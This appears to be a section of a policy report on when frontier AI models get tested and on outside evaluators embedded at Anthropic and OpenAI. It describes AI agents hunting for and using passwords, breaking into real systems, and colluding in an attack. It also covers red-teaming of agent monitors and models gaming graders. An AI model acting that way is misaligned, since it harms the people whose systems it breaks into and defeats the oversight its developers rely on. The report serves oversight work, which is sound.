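| March | Staff try a snapshot | Another evaluation, if new users are a trigger point | Probably nothing yet |
| April | The model writes much of the company's code | Possibly a full assessment, if the work is in the EU | Review of the risks before "extensive" use, then quarterly summaries |
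| June | Release | Full assessment and detailed report | Public report |
| September | An update adds new tools | New full assessment first, if the change is material | New disclosures, if the company's own criteria call for them |
| December | Six months after release | Updated report, unless an exception applies | Quarterly summaries continue |

In February, the model learns from a faulty training task to search for passwords it hasn't been given, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did. Under the Code, the company might find this at its next trigger point, return to an earlier snapshot and lose a few days. But if the company tests only the model's knowledge of weapons at these points, it will probably miss the habit while still complying with its own schedule.

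By April the model has access to the company's code and has started using passwords it finds there. The company must now send California and New York a summary of the risks from internal use. If its monitoring has missed the password use, the summary will leave it out, and neither state runs its own tests that might find it. If the model uses a stolen password to break into another company, the deadlines for reporting incidents apply even if the developer never planned to release the model.

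The full assessment before release gives the developer another chance to find the fault, but by then four months of further training may have built on the snapshot that first acquired it. The AI Office may get the details even later, because the Code lets a developer acting in good faith send a shorter interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. By then, customers may have had the model for about three weeks.

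## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Regulators mostly learn what a developer chooses to report. Since March 2026, a few outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can see some of what the companies don't report. These arrangements are the closest anyone has come to continuous evaluation by outsiders, but most are temporary and all depend on the company's consent.

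### One person, three weeks

Hobbhahn argues for testing during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that risk often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can't learn whether the company's monitors cover all its agents, or what staff do when an alert arrives. For example, questioning the model would not have revealed how OpenAI's staff handled the alert in June.

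In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and some now have patches. METR also produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to test later versions of the monitoring system.

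The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and even within METR only some staff saw a redacted version. The public therefore has to take METR's word for how serious the weaknesses were. The secrecy seems justified in this case, because a published description would help people evade the monitoring and might end up in the training data of the models that Anthropic wants to monitor.

At about the same time, METR did a broader, shallower assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined how each company used its models instead of testing one upcoming model. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI followed in the summer.

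### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) relays the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction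 was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of the four have described their terms in some detail.

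| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited by agreed rules, but covers training, tests and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
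| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | Public reports, which may explain the limits on the work | Editorial control, but redactions of non-public information and nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's pilot comes closest to testing throughout development. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for, which is a reason to test at several points in training.

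In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is useful because OpenAI can't refuse something important without the public hearing about it.

The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If a team working under these terms had found the problem in June, it could have told OpenAI and its board's safety committee, but not Hugging Face or the public.

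NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access given in the pilot as much more restricted than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether the limits were temporary.

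### What METR found with more access

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims with different amounts of access, so it is possible to see roughly what the access added.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had relatively little access when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They read the internal version of Anthropic's August report but did not have employee-like access, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it redacted nothing. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also became more worried after reading examples missing from the public version,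 which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research went further. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, but the evidence it reviewed was still mostly the company's own account.

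METR then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, mostly before the announcement of employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

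METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, but considers this substantially uncertain. METR is therefore fairly confident that progress has sped up, but less confident about the size of the speed-up and least confident about its cause.

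The finding affects how often AI models should be tested. Anthropic's policy commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. If METR's main estimate is right, six months now brings about as much progress as a year used to.

METR could also compare Anthropic's published writing with its private writing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

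METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was clearly below a factor of two, but the company was not sure.

Outside scrutiny also helped by accident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were gathering transcripts for METR in August when they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts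 and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, seven months after it happened, but might have taken longer without METR's request.

### What the public could not check

The November assessment shows that an evaluator with extensive access may still be unable to publish much of what it sees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

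For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The set categories for redaction it announced in October are much narrower, so later reports may reveal more. But one of those categories is information about architecture, and a company could argue that this covers much of the evidence about the speed of its research.

In late November, the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and technology asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

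Full publication would let other experts judge whether METR's interpretation was reasonable. It might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. For now, a legislature has to decide what to do about a serious finding without seeing most of the reasons for it.

### The case for staying all year

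Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, want evaluators to stay permanently. The evaluators would start by examining how a company monitors its agents, how it limits what they can do, and whether its models are aligned. They would have the same access as staff who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Evaluators who stay can check whether a correction still works months later, and they already know the company's systems when something goes wrong.

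The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much difference this could make. OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs around May 26, about 46 days before the break-in. Suppose that warning signs are visible for w days, and that evaluators make one visit of v days at a random time of year. The visit overlaps with the warning signs if it starts at any point in a period of v + w days, so the chance of an overlap is

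(v + w) / 365

The chance that evaluators are there in time is 67/365, or about 18 percent, for a three-week visit. It rises to about 48 percent for two six-week visits spaced evenly through the year, and to 100 percent for evaluators who are there permanently. OpenAI's own staff were present throughout, but people who are present may still be looking at something else, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that evaluators catch the problem.

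Charnock and colleagues also recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering the findings, the evidence and its limits, and any advice the company had not yet followed. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions, and evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered. These reports would make it harder for a company to ignore a problem for a year. But they would be too slow to prevent something like the July attack. With reports 91 days apart, a 46-day warning period would have about a 49 percent chance of falling entirely between two of them.

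Evaluators need someone to tell about urgent problems. Under the proposal, a senior employee responsible for safety would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if the company failed to act. This would have been an improvement on OpenAI's response in June. But the agents' break-in in July came three days after they began exchanging messages, and boards rarely act that fast. Evaluators probably also need a direct line, at any hour, to someone who can pause a run.

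### Cost, consent and independence

The work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, plus the hours that Anthropic's staff spent helping them. This costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

Companies have more reason to worry about confidentiality, because an evaluator in the office may see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before they join a competitor. They add that working on site can be safer than sending the same material to evaluators elsewhere. A company may also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal, but that possibility gives the public a good reason to want them there.

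The most serious weakness is that evaluators can't make a company do anything. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run, an internal use or a release. Transluce can take disagreements about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee, but OpenAI makes the final decision. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner represents a government agency that can order the bank to change.

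Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

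Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. METR also takes no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and its reviews this autumn do not look like the work of a captured evaluator. The point about authority still stands, though, because Anthropic could end the arrangement and would be most tempted to do so when METR had found something serious. Ending it would attract attention, which gives METR some leverage, but only while the public and the government care.

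The objection about staffing also remains valid. Six people can't read 481 million transcripts, so they have to rely on AI models to search them. They may well use models from the company they are checking, as METR did at OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

More money would bring more staff, but it could also make evaluators less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI. A firm that has invested a billion dollars in inspecting AI companies needs them to keep inviting it back, and it may hesitate to publish something that would discourage another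 company from letting it in. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should be independent and admits that there is no settled way to fund them.

### How much an audit can establish

Two evaluators can both describe a company as safe and mean different things, depending on what they could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper treats this as the best anyone was doing at the time. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers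 and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to be approaching AAL-2, since its staff can interview people and examine data about the company's research as a whole. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, because OpenAI selects most of what the team will see. Neither arrangement could rule out a determined attempt to hide something. Staff from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more auditing, helped to write the paper. Their involvement doesn't make the scale less useful, especially as their own work rates only modestly on it.

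Brundage and colleagues also want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", in which each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true. This would help with reviews like METR's, which appeared in October and November but covered the risk from Anthropic's models as of July. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the meantime, so a reader could easily mistake a conclusion about the older models for approval of the newer one.

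The paper proposes several safeguards for auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors. Illinois will require annual audits, which would give auditors a legal role that doesn't depend on a company's invitation.

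### Royce's test specialists

Like Royce's test specialists, embedded evaluators did not design what they are examining. Royce relied on good documents to make up for that, but documents only partly do so for frontier models. METR had access to the documents and the people who wrote them, but the evidence was still ambiguous, and the Anthropic staff who built the models did not fully understand it either.

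Royce didn't need testers from outside the contractor, because a missed fault would hurt the contractor and its customer, so both had good reason to want honest results. An AI company's mistakes can also harm outsiders, so its evaluators have to be independent of the company as well as of the model's designers, and able to tell outsiders what they find.

Royce's specialists had one advantage over METR's team. The test phase came between finishing the program and using it, so its use had to wait for their tests. Anthropic goes on training and using models while METR's team works, with no separate phase for the team's evaluation.
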